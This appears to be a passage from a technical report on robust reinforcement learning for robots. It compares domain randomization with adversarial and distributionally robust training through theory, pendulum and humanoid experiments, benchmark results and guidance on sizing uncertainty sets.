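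Averaging is unusually protective in these problems because an unstable system has an infinite long-run cost. A controller that fails to stabilize even 0.1 percent of the randomized systems has an infinite average cost, so it cannot be optimal. In the running example, by contrast, failure has a finite cost, so a policy can make up for rare failures with slightly better ordinary performance. The results for linear systems therefore don't show that averaging protects a robot whose reward penalizes falls only modestly.

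These guarantees describe the controller with the lowest average cost, which training still has to find. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, prove that gradient descent finds the best controller for a fixed sample of systems if the systems are similar enough. Gradient descent must start from a controller that stabilizes every system in the sample, and they also give a way to find one. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, draw new systems at every gradient step, as robot training usually does, and prove that this gets as close to the best controller as desired. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) analyzes another algorithm and guarantees only that it approaches controllers that no small change improves, unless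 a further condition holds.

The similarity requirement is strict. In Nguyen-Le and Matni's version, the matrices of any two systems may differ by at most 0.00002, and usually by much less. They did not apply this limit in their own experiment, which balanced a pole on a cart, with pole lengths drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8 meters. Across 1,000 trials, drawing eight new systems at each step took 22 percent longer than reusing the same eight but produced better and more consistent controllers, so training can evidently work far outside the conditions of the proofs.

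### Memory and specialization

A controller that uses past states can stabilize sets of systems that no fixed gain on the current state can. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the next state is ax + u, plus noise, and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. A controller of the form u = kx multiplies the state by a + k at each step, so stability requires a + k to lie between −1 and 1. So k must be between −2.1 and −0.1 if a is 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 if a is −1.1, and no k satisfies both. But setting u to −0.21 times the previous state stabilizes both systems. The previous state has the same sign as the current one if a is positive and the opposite sign if a is negative, so u counteracts ax in both cases without the controller knowing a.

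A policy with a longer memory can identify the physics more precisely. Suppose the robot in the running example loses 2 points taking a few test steps to recognize the floor, then uses the best policy for it. Its returns on the three floors are 98, 73 and 48. Its average under p₀ is about 89, well above the fast policy's 80, and its worst case is only 2 points below the cautious policy's, so the conflict between average and worst-case performance almost disappears.

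This solution depends on the floor staying the same. Randomized training usually keeps ξ fixed throughout an episode, so the policy learns to rely on early observations throughout. If the floor later changes to the extreme one, the robot may keep using the fast policy.

A calculation with only the typical and extreme floors shows how slowly such a policy can react. Suppose each step on the typical floor doubles the odds that the floor is typical, and each step on the extreme floor halves them. The odds start at 14 to 1, as under p₀. If the floor becomes extreme after 100 steps, a policy that treats the floor as fixed needs another 104 steps before it assigns the extreme floor the higher probability. If training instead redraws the floor with a probability of 1 percent at each step, the odds never grow as large, and the policy needs only 10 steps after the change.

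In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) studied this loss of robustness by tracking what a policy could infer about the hidden parameter from its observations so far. If the parameter never changes during an episode, the remaining uncertainty can't grow on average, and it often shrinks to zero. They call this vanishing ambiguity. Their alternative, stationary ambiguity, lets the uncertainty rise and fall but not shrink systematically over the episode.

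Their experiments are in financial hedging, not robotics. A neural network trades a stock to offset the changing value of a contract. The hidden parameter in the main test is volatility, which measures how much the stock's price fluctuates. One network trained with volatility that stayed fixed within each episode. For the other, volatility had a 1 percent chance of being redrawn at each step, so it stayed the same throughout the 64 trading steps in about half the episodes. Both networks had memory and could observe prices for 64 steps before trading.

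The table gives a risk score that emphasizes large losses, so lower is better. The last two rows show the test that most favored each network, chosen from many combinations of volatility before and during trading.

| Test | Trained with fixed volatility | Trained with occasional changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with fixed volatility | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Simulator with occasional changes | 10.19 | 10.15 |
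| Test that most favored occasional changes | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Test that most favored fixed volatility | 5.42 | 5.93 |

The average scores in the first two rows hardly differ, even in the simulator where volatility can change, because large changes are rare there. But in tests with deliberate shifts, the network trained with fixed volatility did worst when a calm market suddenly became volatile. The other network handled this better but lost some performance when volatility stayed low. Mueller and colleagues also trained small networks to read the estimated volatility from each trading network's memory. After volatility jumped from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimate from the network trained with fixed volatility moved more slowly than the other's, yet its uncertainty range stayed narrow.

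The same reasoning should apply to a robot with memory whose motors heat up or whose load shifts, but these experiments don't show how large the effect would be. In hedging, the network's trades don't affect the simulated prices, whereas a robot's actions affect what it senses, so it can test the floor again, and a sudden slip may reveal a change at once.

### Wider ranges

A designer who doubts p₀ might randomize over wider ranges. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 simulated control tasks in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained with no randomization and with four levels of randomization in body mass, damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the robot's parts. The table gives two of the ranges as multiples of the nominal value.

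| Training range | Mass | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 |

They used three learning algorithms: PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the system and plans with it. They then tested each trained policy in 15 simulators with parameters from the narrow ranges and 15 with parameters outside them. In the second group, for example, masses were 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times the nominal value. The broad and extensive ranges fully cover these masses.

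Widening the randomization ranges in training did not steadily improve the results for any of the algorithms. In the simulators close to nominal, narrow randomization often helped, and widening the ranges could reduce the gain. In the shifted simulators, the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat the narrow and moderate ones. When the task was to spin an object with a finger, narrow randomization did well with all three algorithms, even though every shifted simulator lay outside the training range.

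Hamed and colleagues suggest that wider ranges make the task harder to learn and give the policy less experience with any particular physics. A policy that can't identify the physics also has to compromise between more kinds of behavior. The tests don't separate these explanations, and they took place entirely in simulation. They also used only the best of several training runs, so they don't show how wider ranges affect the reliability of training.

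If the difficulty is mainly in learning, widening the ranges gradually may help. He and Xu describe automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

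## What do experiments in simulation and on real machines show?

Two studies on real machines compare adversarial training with training on randomized simulators. One used small laboratory pendulums and the other a humanoid robot. A benchmark from October 2026 makes a much wider comparison, but only in simulation.

### Two pendulums with added weights

In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021) tested worst-case training on two machines that must swing a hanging pendulum up and balance it. On the cart-pole, the pendulum hangs from a motor-driven cart on a track, and on the Furuta pendulum, it hangs from the end of a horizontal arm that a motor turns. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) describes the same experiments in more detail.

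Their method, robust fitted value iteration, solves a robust Bellman equation with a neural network that estimates the value V of every state. The equation requires the adversary's most harmful move in each state. Pinto and colleagues trained a second network to find such moves, but Lutter and colleagues calculate them directly. Suppose the adversary can add a disturbance d, of size at most b, to the rate at which the state changes. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so the most harmful disturbance points the opposite way:

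d = −b ∇V / |∇V|

For example, if ∇V is (3, 4) and b is 0.5, then |∇V| is 5 and the adversary chooses d = (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers V at a rate of 2.5. If the motor command enters the equations of motion linearly and the reward subtracts a suitable penalty for using the motor, a similar formula gives the best command, so one network determines both the disturbance and the command.

Training combined four adversaries, which disturbed the state, the motor command, the measurements and the model's parameters. The parameter adversary could change each parameter by up to 15 percent, and its formula always gives a value at one end or the other of that range. The value can switch ends from one moment to the next, so this is a step-wise adversary.

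Lutter and colleagues compared the robust controller with one from the same method without an adversary. They also trained controllers with three reinforcement learning algorithms (SAC, PPO and DDPG), with and without random variation of the physical parameters. The table shows results on the unmodified machines. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Cart-pole: success | Cart-pole: reward | Furuta: success | Furuta: reward |
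|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration | 100% | −74 | 100% | −278 |
| Same method, no adversary | 73% | −144 | 100% | −82 |
| SAC | 53% | −145 | 100% | −351 |
| SAC, randomized | 40% | −296 | 100% | −92 |
| PPO | 0% | −184 | 60% | −755 |
| PPO, randomized | 40% | −144 | 100% | −81 |
| DDPG | 7% | −459 | 100% | −147 |
| DDPG, randomized | 0% | −318 | 100% | −157 |

The reinforcement learning controllers in the table started their training episodes from a wide range of pendulum angles. Versions that always started near the hanging position mostly did worse. One of these versions, randomized SAC, succeeded in every run on both machines, but its average reward on the cart-pole was only −395.

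All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per controller. If so, on the cart-pole the robust controller succeeded in all 15 runs and the one trained without an adversary in 11. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it could still be luck. Randomized SAC and PPO succeeded in six runs each, and the robust controller's lead over them is much too large to be luck.

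The robust controller did well on the cart-pole because it responded to small errors with large commands. The cart's drive has play in its gears and stiction (friction that holds a part still until the force on it is large enough). The large commands broke the stiction and kept the cart near the center of the track. The controller trained without the adversary responded gently to small errors, so the pendulum had to tip noticeably before the cart moved, and the cart kept drifting back and forth.

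Worst-case training produced this behavior because the adversary keeps pushing the pendulum off its path to the upright position. The value V therefore drops steeply on both sides of that path, and the steep gradient makes the controller correct strongly. In earlier examples, worst-case training produced robots that shuffled or stood still, but the pendulum controller used the motor more because it was cautious about leaving its path.

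The same forcefulness worked badly on the Furuta pendulum. The robust controller always got the pendulum upright, but then switched rapidly between strong commands in opposite directions, which made the pendulum chatter. About 90 percent of its penalty for motor use came from balancing, compared with 10 percent for the controller without an adversary. Lutter and colleagues attribute the chatter to small delays in the control loop and the pendulum's very low friction.

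A simple model shows why delay matters so much here. Suppose a controller always pushes an error x toward zero at full strength, so that x changes at a speed of 1 per second. If the command arrives 0.01 seconds late, x overshoots zero and oscillates forever between 0.01 and −0.01, with a period of 0.04 seconds. With a gentler controller that changes x at a rate of −10x, x settles at zero despite the same delay.

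None of the four adversaries could delay a command, so training did not penalize sensitivity to delays. Lutter and colleagues call worst-case optimization "a double-edged sword" because the stiffness it produces can help on one machine and cause new problems on another.

Lutter and colleagues also attached small weights to the pendulums, or moved the center of mass toward the pivot to imitate a lighter pendulum. On the Furuta pendulum, the robust controller's swing-up hardly changed. Once the added weight reached 3 grams, an eighth of the pendulum's 24 grams, the controller without an adversary failed several times before succeeding. The randomized controllers also began to fail on both machines as the weights increased. On the cart-pole, the robust controller failed slightly more often with added weight, which they attribute to the play in the gears.

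These results favor the robust controller, but they don't isolate the effect of the worst-case objective. The randomized controllers trained only with varied physical parameters, while the adversaries could also disturb the state, the commands and the measurements. Lutter and colleagues note that randomization did not cover stiction and gear play, the main errors in the cart-pole simulator. The learning methods also differed. Value iteration sampled the full range of states and used the known equations of motion. Even without an adversary, it matched the best randomized controller on the Furuta pendulum. The fairest comparison is between value iteration with and without the adversary, but it doesn't involve randomization.

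Sampling every kind of state was also essential for training against the adversary. A version of the method that learned only from states the current policy visited failed on both machines against the full-strength adversary, often by learning to do nothing, because training never revealed that balancing was possible. It began to fail at about 30 percent of the adversary's full strength on the cart-pole and about 10 percent on the Furuta pendulum. The version that sampled every kind of state learned the task at full strength, so doing nothing was a training failure and not the solution to the max-min problem. Sampling the full range of states is practical only for simple machines. These two need four numbers each to describe their state, far fewer than a walking robot.

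### A humanoid on stairs and gravel

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) worked with the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their adversary is a neural network that can alter the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, motor commands, joint controller settings and joint torques. It can therefore introduce false measurements as well as changes in physics.

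The adversary receives a reward when the robot falls, tilts or moves unsteadily. At each step it decides whether to attack. Each attack reduces its reward by a penalty λ, so it learns to save its attacks for moments when the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, it made no attacks while the robot was on flat ground, then attacked a few times as the robot reached a flight of stairs and made it fall.

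Training starts from a policy that can already walk, then alternates between updating the adversary and the policy. The adversary's reward is not the negative of the policy's, so the method does not solve a max-min problem and gives no worst-case guarantee.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a second policy with random perturbations of the same quantities, within the same limits. They then ran the real robot over each of five terrains 20 times with each policy.

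| Terrain | Randomization | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, the robot succeeded in 90 of 100 trials after adversarial training and 64 of 100 after randomization. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on gravel, sand or grass alone could be, since 20 trials are too few to reliably distinguish a 70 percent success rate from a 90 percent one.

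The randomized policy often tripped where two terrains met, because the ridges there were too thin for the robot's laser scanner to map. The adversary had distorted that map during training, which may explain part of the improvement. In another test, the robot had to copy a 48-second dance. The randomized policy lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished.

Because the two methods used the same perturbation limits, this is a better test of adversarial against random training than the pendulum experiments. But the success rates don't show how much the result depends on a lucky training run. Adversarial training also started from an already trained policy, and Zhang and colleagues don't state whether the randomized policy received the same total amount of training.

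The evidence that the timing of attacks matters comes from simulation, because the hardware trials did not include an adversary that attacks at every step. When Zhang and colleagues tested policies in simulation without perturbations, a policy trained under constant attacks did worse than one trained with randomization, and its performance fell further as the training attacks got stronger. Performance fell more slowly with selective attacks.

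The penalty λ also has to be tuned. In the movement-copying task, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 made attacks rarer and improved the policy, but raising it to 10 left too few attacks to learn from.

### Gaps in the hardware evidence

Neither study trained a controller against a worst-case distribution over physical parameters. Of the experiments described earlier, DRAGEN's grasping trials on a real arm come closest, but its adversary generated new object shapes and did not vary the physics during training. Khor and Weng applied a worst-case distribution to a real humanoid, but only to rank policies that were already trained, and the comparisons of RAPO with other methods were in simulation. These experiments therefore don't show whether a worst-case distribution over masses, friction and delays produces better real controllers than either randomization or a worst-case adversary.

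The hardware results also come from the teams that developed the methods, as is common in robot learning. He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. In 145 cases, the experiment isolated the effect of whatever the robot was reusing, such as a policy or a simulator. Only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition. They chose the papers for relevance, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

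### A benchmark with 273 perturbation settings

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods from many papers under common conditions. The library contains 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, and its tests cover 273 perturbation settings. This team is different from the Chen and colleagues who analyzed domain randomization in 2021.

The main comparison used 20 of the algorithms and 220 settings at four levels of difficulty. In the walking tasks, for example, gravity, body shape and motor strength differ from their normal values by 10 percent at the first level and 40 percent at the fourth. Some algorithms learned by interacting with a simulator, and others from a fixed set of recorded data. Each algorithm had five training runs, with 20 test episodes per setting. For the simulated walking robots, a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy.

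The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the first level and 5.1 points more at the fourth. Both groups did worse as the changes grew. The advantage probably shrank partly because robust training prepared the policies only for small changes. Domain randomization, for instance, varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by 10 percent in the walking tasks, so the three harder levels lay outside its training range. A gap can also shrink because every policy starts to fail.

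Some robust methods build on stronger learning algorithms than others, so the 10.3-point figure does not measure the benefit of robust training alone. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared methods with the algorithms they were built on. One group of methods, which learns from recorded data with the help of a model that generates possible futures, scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm but only 2.5 points above its own underlying algorithm (95 percent interval −0.3 to 4.9).

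Another group of methods, domain randomization and Pinto and colleagues' adversarial forces, changes the simulated environment during training. This group gained 6.6 points over its underlying algorithms, with an interval from 3.8 to 9.6, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The combined figure doesn't show how much each of the two methods contributed.

In a separate test on the one-legged Hopper, Chen and colleagues examined one kind of change at a time. Among the methods that learn in a simulator, domain randomization scored highest when the dynamics changed, for example through weaker motors, pushes or random disturbances of the motion. It also scored highest when commands or measurements arrived late, although its training had not varied the delay. A method that trains against false sensor readings scored highest when the observations or actions were perturbed.

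The randomized policy's lead under changed dynamics is weaker evidence against training with adversarial forces than it seems. The randomized policy was trained with SAC, while the policies trained against adversarial forces used PPO or TRPO. Chen and colleagues found that algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better on the walking tasks, so SAC may account for part of the lead. The adversary was also weak compared with the test, pushing Hopper's foot with at most 5 newtons, while the test applied 60 newtons to the torso.

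Combined changes were much harder to handle. Chen and colleagues took one of the best methods of each type and tested both on Hopper while changing friction, mass and motor strength, pushing the robot hard, adding noise to the torques and delaying commands by 8 to 16 milliseconds. Both methods scored less than half as much as under normal conditions. Delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, even though these delays are no longer than those Tan and colleagues measured on the real Minitaur.

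None of the 17 robust methods reweights complete simulators whose physics stay fixed throughout an episode. The closest is RAMU, which applies a risk measure to sampled next states at every step. The benchmark therefore tests randomization and several kinds of adversary, but not distributional robustness over simulators.

### When success hides damage

Chen and colleagues also had a simulated Franka arm open a drawer. They compared five PPO-based methods with values of friction, mass, damping, arm settings and delay outside the training ranges. They trained each method three times and ran 128 test episodes per condition. An episode succeeded if the drawer opened more than 30 centimeters. They separately recorded a penalty for pushing the arm's joints toward their limits, and set a maximum total penalty for each episode.

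Randomized PPO and SPiDR both reached the best success rate, 99.6 percent. Randomized PPO exceeded the cost limit in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within it in 84 percent of episodes.

SPiDR also trains on randomized simulators, so these results don't show that randomization is unsafe or that SPiDR replaces it. SPiDR adds the joint cost to the training problem and becomes more cautious when the simulators' predictions of what will happen next differ. Randomized PPO did not have to respect the cost limit, so nothing in training stopped it from learning to open the drawer in a way that strained the arm. Changing the distribution over simulators would not fix this if the training objective still left out the strain.

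A similar problem appeared in a simulated G1 humanoid. When commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

### How the choice of test can decide the winner

Experimenters can average the results over many conditions, report the result in the worst condition, or let an adversary choose the conditions. The table shows how this choice changes the results in the running example. The second row assumes ordinary trials that happen to include no extreme floor, and the last row uses the worst distribution for each policy within a KL budget of 0.24.

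| Test | Fast | Balanced | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over p₀ | **80** | 79.25 | 50 |
| Average without the extreme floor | **89.5** | 82.4 | 50 |
| Average with equal weights | 20 | **60** | 50 |
| Worst floor | −100 | 20 | **50** |
| Worst distribution | 39 | **66** | 50 |

Published results contain similar reversals. In experiments by Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, domain randomization beat M2TD3 on average but lost to it with the least favorable parameters, so reporting only one of these measures could have made either method look better.

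On the Furuta pendulum, whether value iteration does better with or without the adversary depends on the measure. Both versions succeed 100 percent of the time on the unmodified machine, but the one without the adversary has a far better total reward. The robust version is at least as good if only the swing-up counts, because most of its penalty comes from chattering afterward. With added weights, it also swings the pendulum up more reliably.

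Averages depend on how often each condition appears in the test. Giving equal weight to gravity 10 percent and 40 percent above normal in a benchmark amounts to choosing a distribution over simulators, even if nobody believes the two are equally likely. Real trials avoid this problem if they sample the conditions of actual use, but they rarely include enough unusual cases. If 5 percent of floors are extreme, 20 random trials have a 36 percent chance of including none, in which case the fast policy looks clearly better than the balanced one. It takes 59 trials to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one extreme floor. Establishing that the fast policy's average is 0.75 points higher would take about 16,000 trials of each policy.

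**The worst condition** reveals failures that an average can hide, but its result depends partly on chance. Suppose a robot has a true success rate of 90 percent on each of five terrains and attempts each one 20 times. About half the time, at least one terrain will show a success rate of 80 percent or lower. Adding conditions tends to lower the worst result further, even if the robot is equally good at all of them. The worst result also depends on which conditions the experimenter includes, as in the earlier example of the frictionless floor.

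**Adversarial tests** can find weaknesses that a fixed list of conditions misses, but the result depends on the adversary's strength. Zhang and colleagues tested policies in simulation with both random perturbations and learned attacks:

| Test | No perturbations in training | Randomization | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

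The gap between randomization and adversarial training was 3 points under random perturbations and almost 96 under learned attacks. On the real robot it was 26 points, although the terrains were not identical. The randomized policy completed 64 of 100 real crossings, so the random perturbations had overstated its reliability and the learned attacks had greatly understated it.

A method also has an advantage in tests that resemble its training. If a policy has the best worst-case or average return over a set of simulators, no other policy can beat it on that measure over the same simulators, so a win there mainly confirms that training worked. A win under conditions the policy did not train for is more informative. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained policy won in two such conditions, narrowly under random perturbations and by a wider margin on real stairs.

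## How should an engineer choose between the two, and how large should the set be?

### What the guarantees mean for 1,000 robots and for one

Suppose a manufacturer ships 1,000 of the robots in the running example, each to a building with one of the three floors. With the cautious policy, every robot has an expected return of at least 50, whatever floor it gets. The balanced policy with a KL budget of 0.24 guarantees only that the fleet averages at least 66, as long as the true proportions of floors are within the budget.

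| Proportions of floors | Typical | Slippery | Extreme | Average, balanced | Average, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in p₀ | 700 | 250 | 50 | 79.25 | 50 |
| Worst within the budget | 503 | 243 | 254 | 66 | 50 |

In the second row, 254 robots with the balanced policy each return 20, which is 30 less than they would with the cautious one. The guarantee allows this because the other 746 return about 82 on average. That may satisfy the manufacturer but not the owners of the 254 robots.

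The fleet average is predictable only if the floors vary independently from building to building. It would then typically differ from its expected value by about 1 point. But if one customer puts all 1,000 robots in a single warehouse with an extreme floor, every robot gets a return of 20.

The expected return of 66 is an average over floors. A single robot has one floor, so its expected return is 85, 75 or 20, and more crossings don't bring it closer to 66. The budget limits the probability of the extreme floor to about 26 percent. The owner of one robot is therefore choosing between a controller with an expected return of 50 on any floor and one that probably returns about 80 but has up to a 26 percent chance of returning 20.

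### How each guarantee can fail

A worst-case guarantee fails wherever reality lies outside the uncertainty set. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 buildings have the frictionless floor, which the designer left out of the set. Cautious robots return −100 there, so the guarantee fails for those ten robots but still holds for the other 990.

The balanced policy's guarantee also no longer holds, because no KL budget covers a floor that p₀ excludes. But the average falls only slightly. If the other 990 buildings are within the budget, the fleet still averages at least 64.

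A wrong reference distribution does more harm to an average. If 40 percent of the floors are extreme, the true distribution has a divergence of about 0.56 from p₀, more than twice the budget. The balanced policy then averages about 57 instead of the guaranteed 66. It is still the better choice, because the cautious policy overtakes it only when more than about 52 percent of floors are extreme. An engineer can check separately how wrong p₀ would have to be to invalidate the guarantee and to change which policy is better.

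No choice of budget helps if all the simulators share the same error. In an example from *SPiDR*, a system moves either to a state with a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. Suppose one action leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 in every simulator and 0.60 in reality, and the other does so with probability 0.50 in every simulator and 0.55 in reality. If the safety limit corresponds to a probability of 0.55, training selects the first action, which earns more and just meets the limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality.

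The example is about domain randomization, but an adversary that picks among these simulators wouldn't help either, since they are all identical. The designer has to leave a margin for errors that don't show up in the simulators.

### Measured ranges and confidence regions

The simplest way to size an uncertainty set is to measure each parameter and use the measurement's margin of error as the range. Tan and colleagues chose their ranges for the Minitaur in roughly this way.

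A set of parameter ranges can be too narrow even if each range is adequate on its own. If ten parameters each have a 95 percent range and their errors are independent, all ten ranges will contain their true values only about 60 percent of the time. Using 99.5 percent ranges raises this to at least 95 percent, even if the errors are dependent. If the errors are normally distributed, this makes each range about 43 percent wider.

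An engineer learns little about the rest of a fleet by measuring one robot carefully. If the engineer measures 39 randomly chosen robots and uses the range from the lowest to the highest value, the next robot has a 5 percent chance of falling outside it. With 19 robots, the chance is 10 percent. These figures assume that later robots come from the same production process and haven't worn down.

For a distributional set, the engineer can start with a proportion that seems possible and compute the budget needed to allow it. In the running example, allowing the share of extreme floors to rise from 5 to 15 percent requires a KL budget of about 0.07, and a rise to 25 percent requires about 0.23.

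Survey data can replace this judgment. If an engineer surveys n floors of three kinds, a large-sample approximation puts the true proportions within a KL divergence of about 3/n from the observed ones, with 95 percent confidence. A survey of 100 floors would give a budget of 0.03, which raises the balanced policy's guaranteed average from 66 to about 75. The budget of 0.24 corresponds to only 12 or 13 floors, and a survey that small has about an even chance of finding no extreme floor. The observed proportion of extreme floors would then be zero, and no KL budget would allow a higher one.

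The survey also has to be a random sample of the places where the robots will work. Confidence regions for physical parameters depend on which effects the simulator models as well. If the simulator has no motor delay, fitting its friction and mass to more recordings of the real robot will shrink the confidence region around values that partly compensate for the missing delay. More data then makes the set smaller without making it more likely to contain the real robot.

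### Updating the set with new observations

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* updates the uncertainty set as data arrive. It starts with a prior estimate of the next-state probabilities for every state and action, then updates that estimate using the number of times each transition occurs. The set contains all distributions within a chosen distance of the updated estimate.

In the earlier example of the two strides, the designer estimated that a long stride causes a fall with probability 0.1. Suppose this estimate has the weight of ten strides, one of which ended in a fall. If the robot falls in 9 of its next 40 long strides, the estimate becomes 10/50, or 0.2. If the radius allows an error of 0.1 in either direction, the plausible range moves from 0–0.2 to 0.1–0.3.

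The method moves the range but keeps its radius fixed, because recalculating the smallest adequate radius after each observation would take too much computation. The designer therefore still chooses the size of the set, while the data determine its center.

The prior also treats every state and action as independent, so a robot that slips in one place learns nothing about the floor a step further on, even though the same friction coefficient affects both. A prior over a few physical parameters would share that information, but it would depend on the simulator having the right form.

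A neural-network version of the method adapted to changing dynamics much faster than robust methods with fixed sets. It has to collect data on the changing system to do this, partly by favoring actions whose value is uncertain. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot may fall while collecting the data.

### Enlarging the budget during training

A large budget can prevent learning if the adversary is too strong for an untrained policy. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with a small budget, and the training program sets how quickly it grows. They use the next-state form of the problem, with a KL budget ρ at every state and action.

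Their rule uses the number η from the one-variable KL formula, which measures how much a slightly larger budget would lower the score. In the running example, η is about 33 at a budget of 0.24, so raising the budget by 0.01 lowers the balanced policy's score by about 0.33. After each round of training, the program changes ρ by a small multiple of

2α(ρ_target − ρ) − γη/(1 − γ)

The first term moves ρ toward the designer's target, with a strength α that the designer also sets. The second limits ρ when extra robustness would greatly reduce the current policy's performance.

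The two terms can balance before ρ reaches the target. With γ = 0.9, α = 5 and an average η of 0.1, they balance when ρ is 0.09 below the target. Satheesh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting difference in worst-case return, but longer training cannot reduce this bound below a certain level. A larger α brings ρ closer to the target and so exposes the policy to a stronger adversary sooner.

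They tested the method on four simulated robots by randomly rescaling physical parameters at the start of each episode. The table gives average returns for two of the robots, with PPO as the learning algorithm.

| Training | Walker2d, up to 10% | Walker2d, up to 50% | HalfCheetah, up to 10% | HalfCheetah, up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1,625 | 611 | 1,468 | 386 |
| Large budget throughout | 477 | 293 | 1,517 | 478 |
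| Budget raised linearly | 896 | 512 | 1,167 | 134 |
| Self-paced budget | 2,015 | 636 | 2,339 | 935 |

On Walker2d, a policy trained with a large budget throughout did worse than ordinary PPO even under the largest changes, so the large budget added no robustness. The self-paced method had the highest average in all four columns, though its lead over PPO in the second is well within the variation between training runs. Raising the budget linearly did worse than ordinary PPO in every column, so starting with a small budget isn't enough by itself.

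The theory doesn't fully explain the gains. The standard versions of these robots move without random noise, so an adversary constrained by KL divergence can't change the next state. Any robustness must therefore come from added noise or from approximations in training.

The method also does not determine how large the set should be, because the designer still has to choose the target budget. An engineer could choose that budget with any of the methods above and then use this method to reach it.

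### What a larger set costs

Kim and Sreenath prove that a policy's return in the nominal simulator exceeds its worst-case return by at most about C√ρ, where ρ is RAPO's step-level KL budget and C doesn't depend on ρ. This also limits how much nominal performance an engineer gives up by training for the worst case:

1. The robust policy's nominal return is at least its own worst-case return.
2. Its worst-case return is at least that of the ordinary policy, because robust training maximizes this quantity.
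3. The ordinary policy's worst-case return is at most C√ρ below its nominal return.

So the robust policy loses at most C√ρ in the nominal simulator, and quadrupling the budget doubles this limit. The argument assumes that training finds the best robust policy, but the Walker2d results show that it may not.

The constant C can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can return more than 100, yet a simple estimate of C gives a limit above 100 once ρ exceeds about 0.0002. An engineer can use the square root to compare small budgets, but not to predict how much a particular budget will reduce the return.

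With only a few policies to choose from, average return falls in jumps as the budget grows. In the running example, raising the budget over simulators from 0.001 leaves the average return under p₀ at 79.25 until the budget reaches about 0.88, where the choice switches to the cautious policy and the average drops to 50. An engineer can look for such jumps by training at several budgets, and should be suspicious of a budget just beyond one.

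Enlarging the set can also raise or lower the amount of data training needs, depending on how the designer measures distance. Chi and colleagues compare robust and ordinary learning when the next-state probabilities are unknown and the learner can sample any state and action. For total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a set radius of 0.1, it needs about a tenth as many.

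This saving comes partly from pessimism. An adversary that can send the robot to the worst state with probability 0.1 from anywhere makes all states nearly equally bad, so the learner has less to learn about how they differ. For the chi-squared divergence, however, robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning.

The comparison changes if the learner can only run episodes in one environment. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) point out that a total-variation adversary can send the robot to states it rarely visits in training, so the data may contain almost nothing about the states that matter most. By contrast, KL and chi-squared adversaries can't add transitions that never occur in the training environment.

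For chi-squared sets, Ghosh and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1 plus the radius. For KL sets, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability that the best robust policy encounters. If that transition is a fall with probability 0.001, this factor is 1,000. A KL adversary can make rare falls much more common, so the learner needs enough examples of them to learn what happens next. Ghosh and colleagues' upper bound for their KL algorithm contains exp(2H²) for a task of H steps. This is e²⁰⁰ for ten steps, which makes the bound useless for planning an experiment.

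These results concern systems with finitely many states and budgets that apply at every step. The sample counts matter most when the data come from a real machine, since extra samples from a fast simulator require only more computing time.

### Separate treatment of safety and performance

An engineer may want strong protection against falls or collisions but not against slightly slow walking. One way to get this is to separate the two in the training problem:

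maximize over π: expected reward, subject to expected safety cost ≤ d

The designer sets the limit d and can then treat the cost pessimistically while using an ordinary average for the reward.

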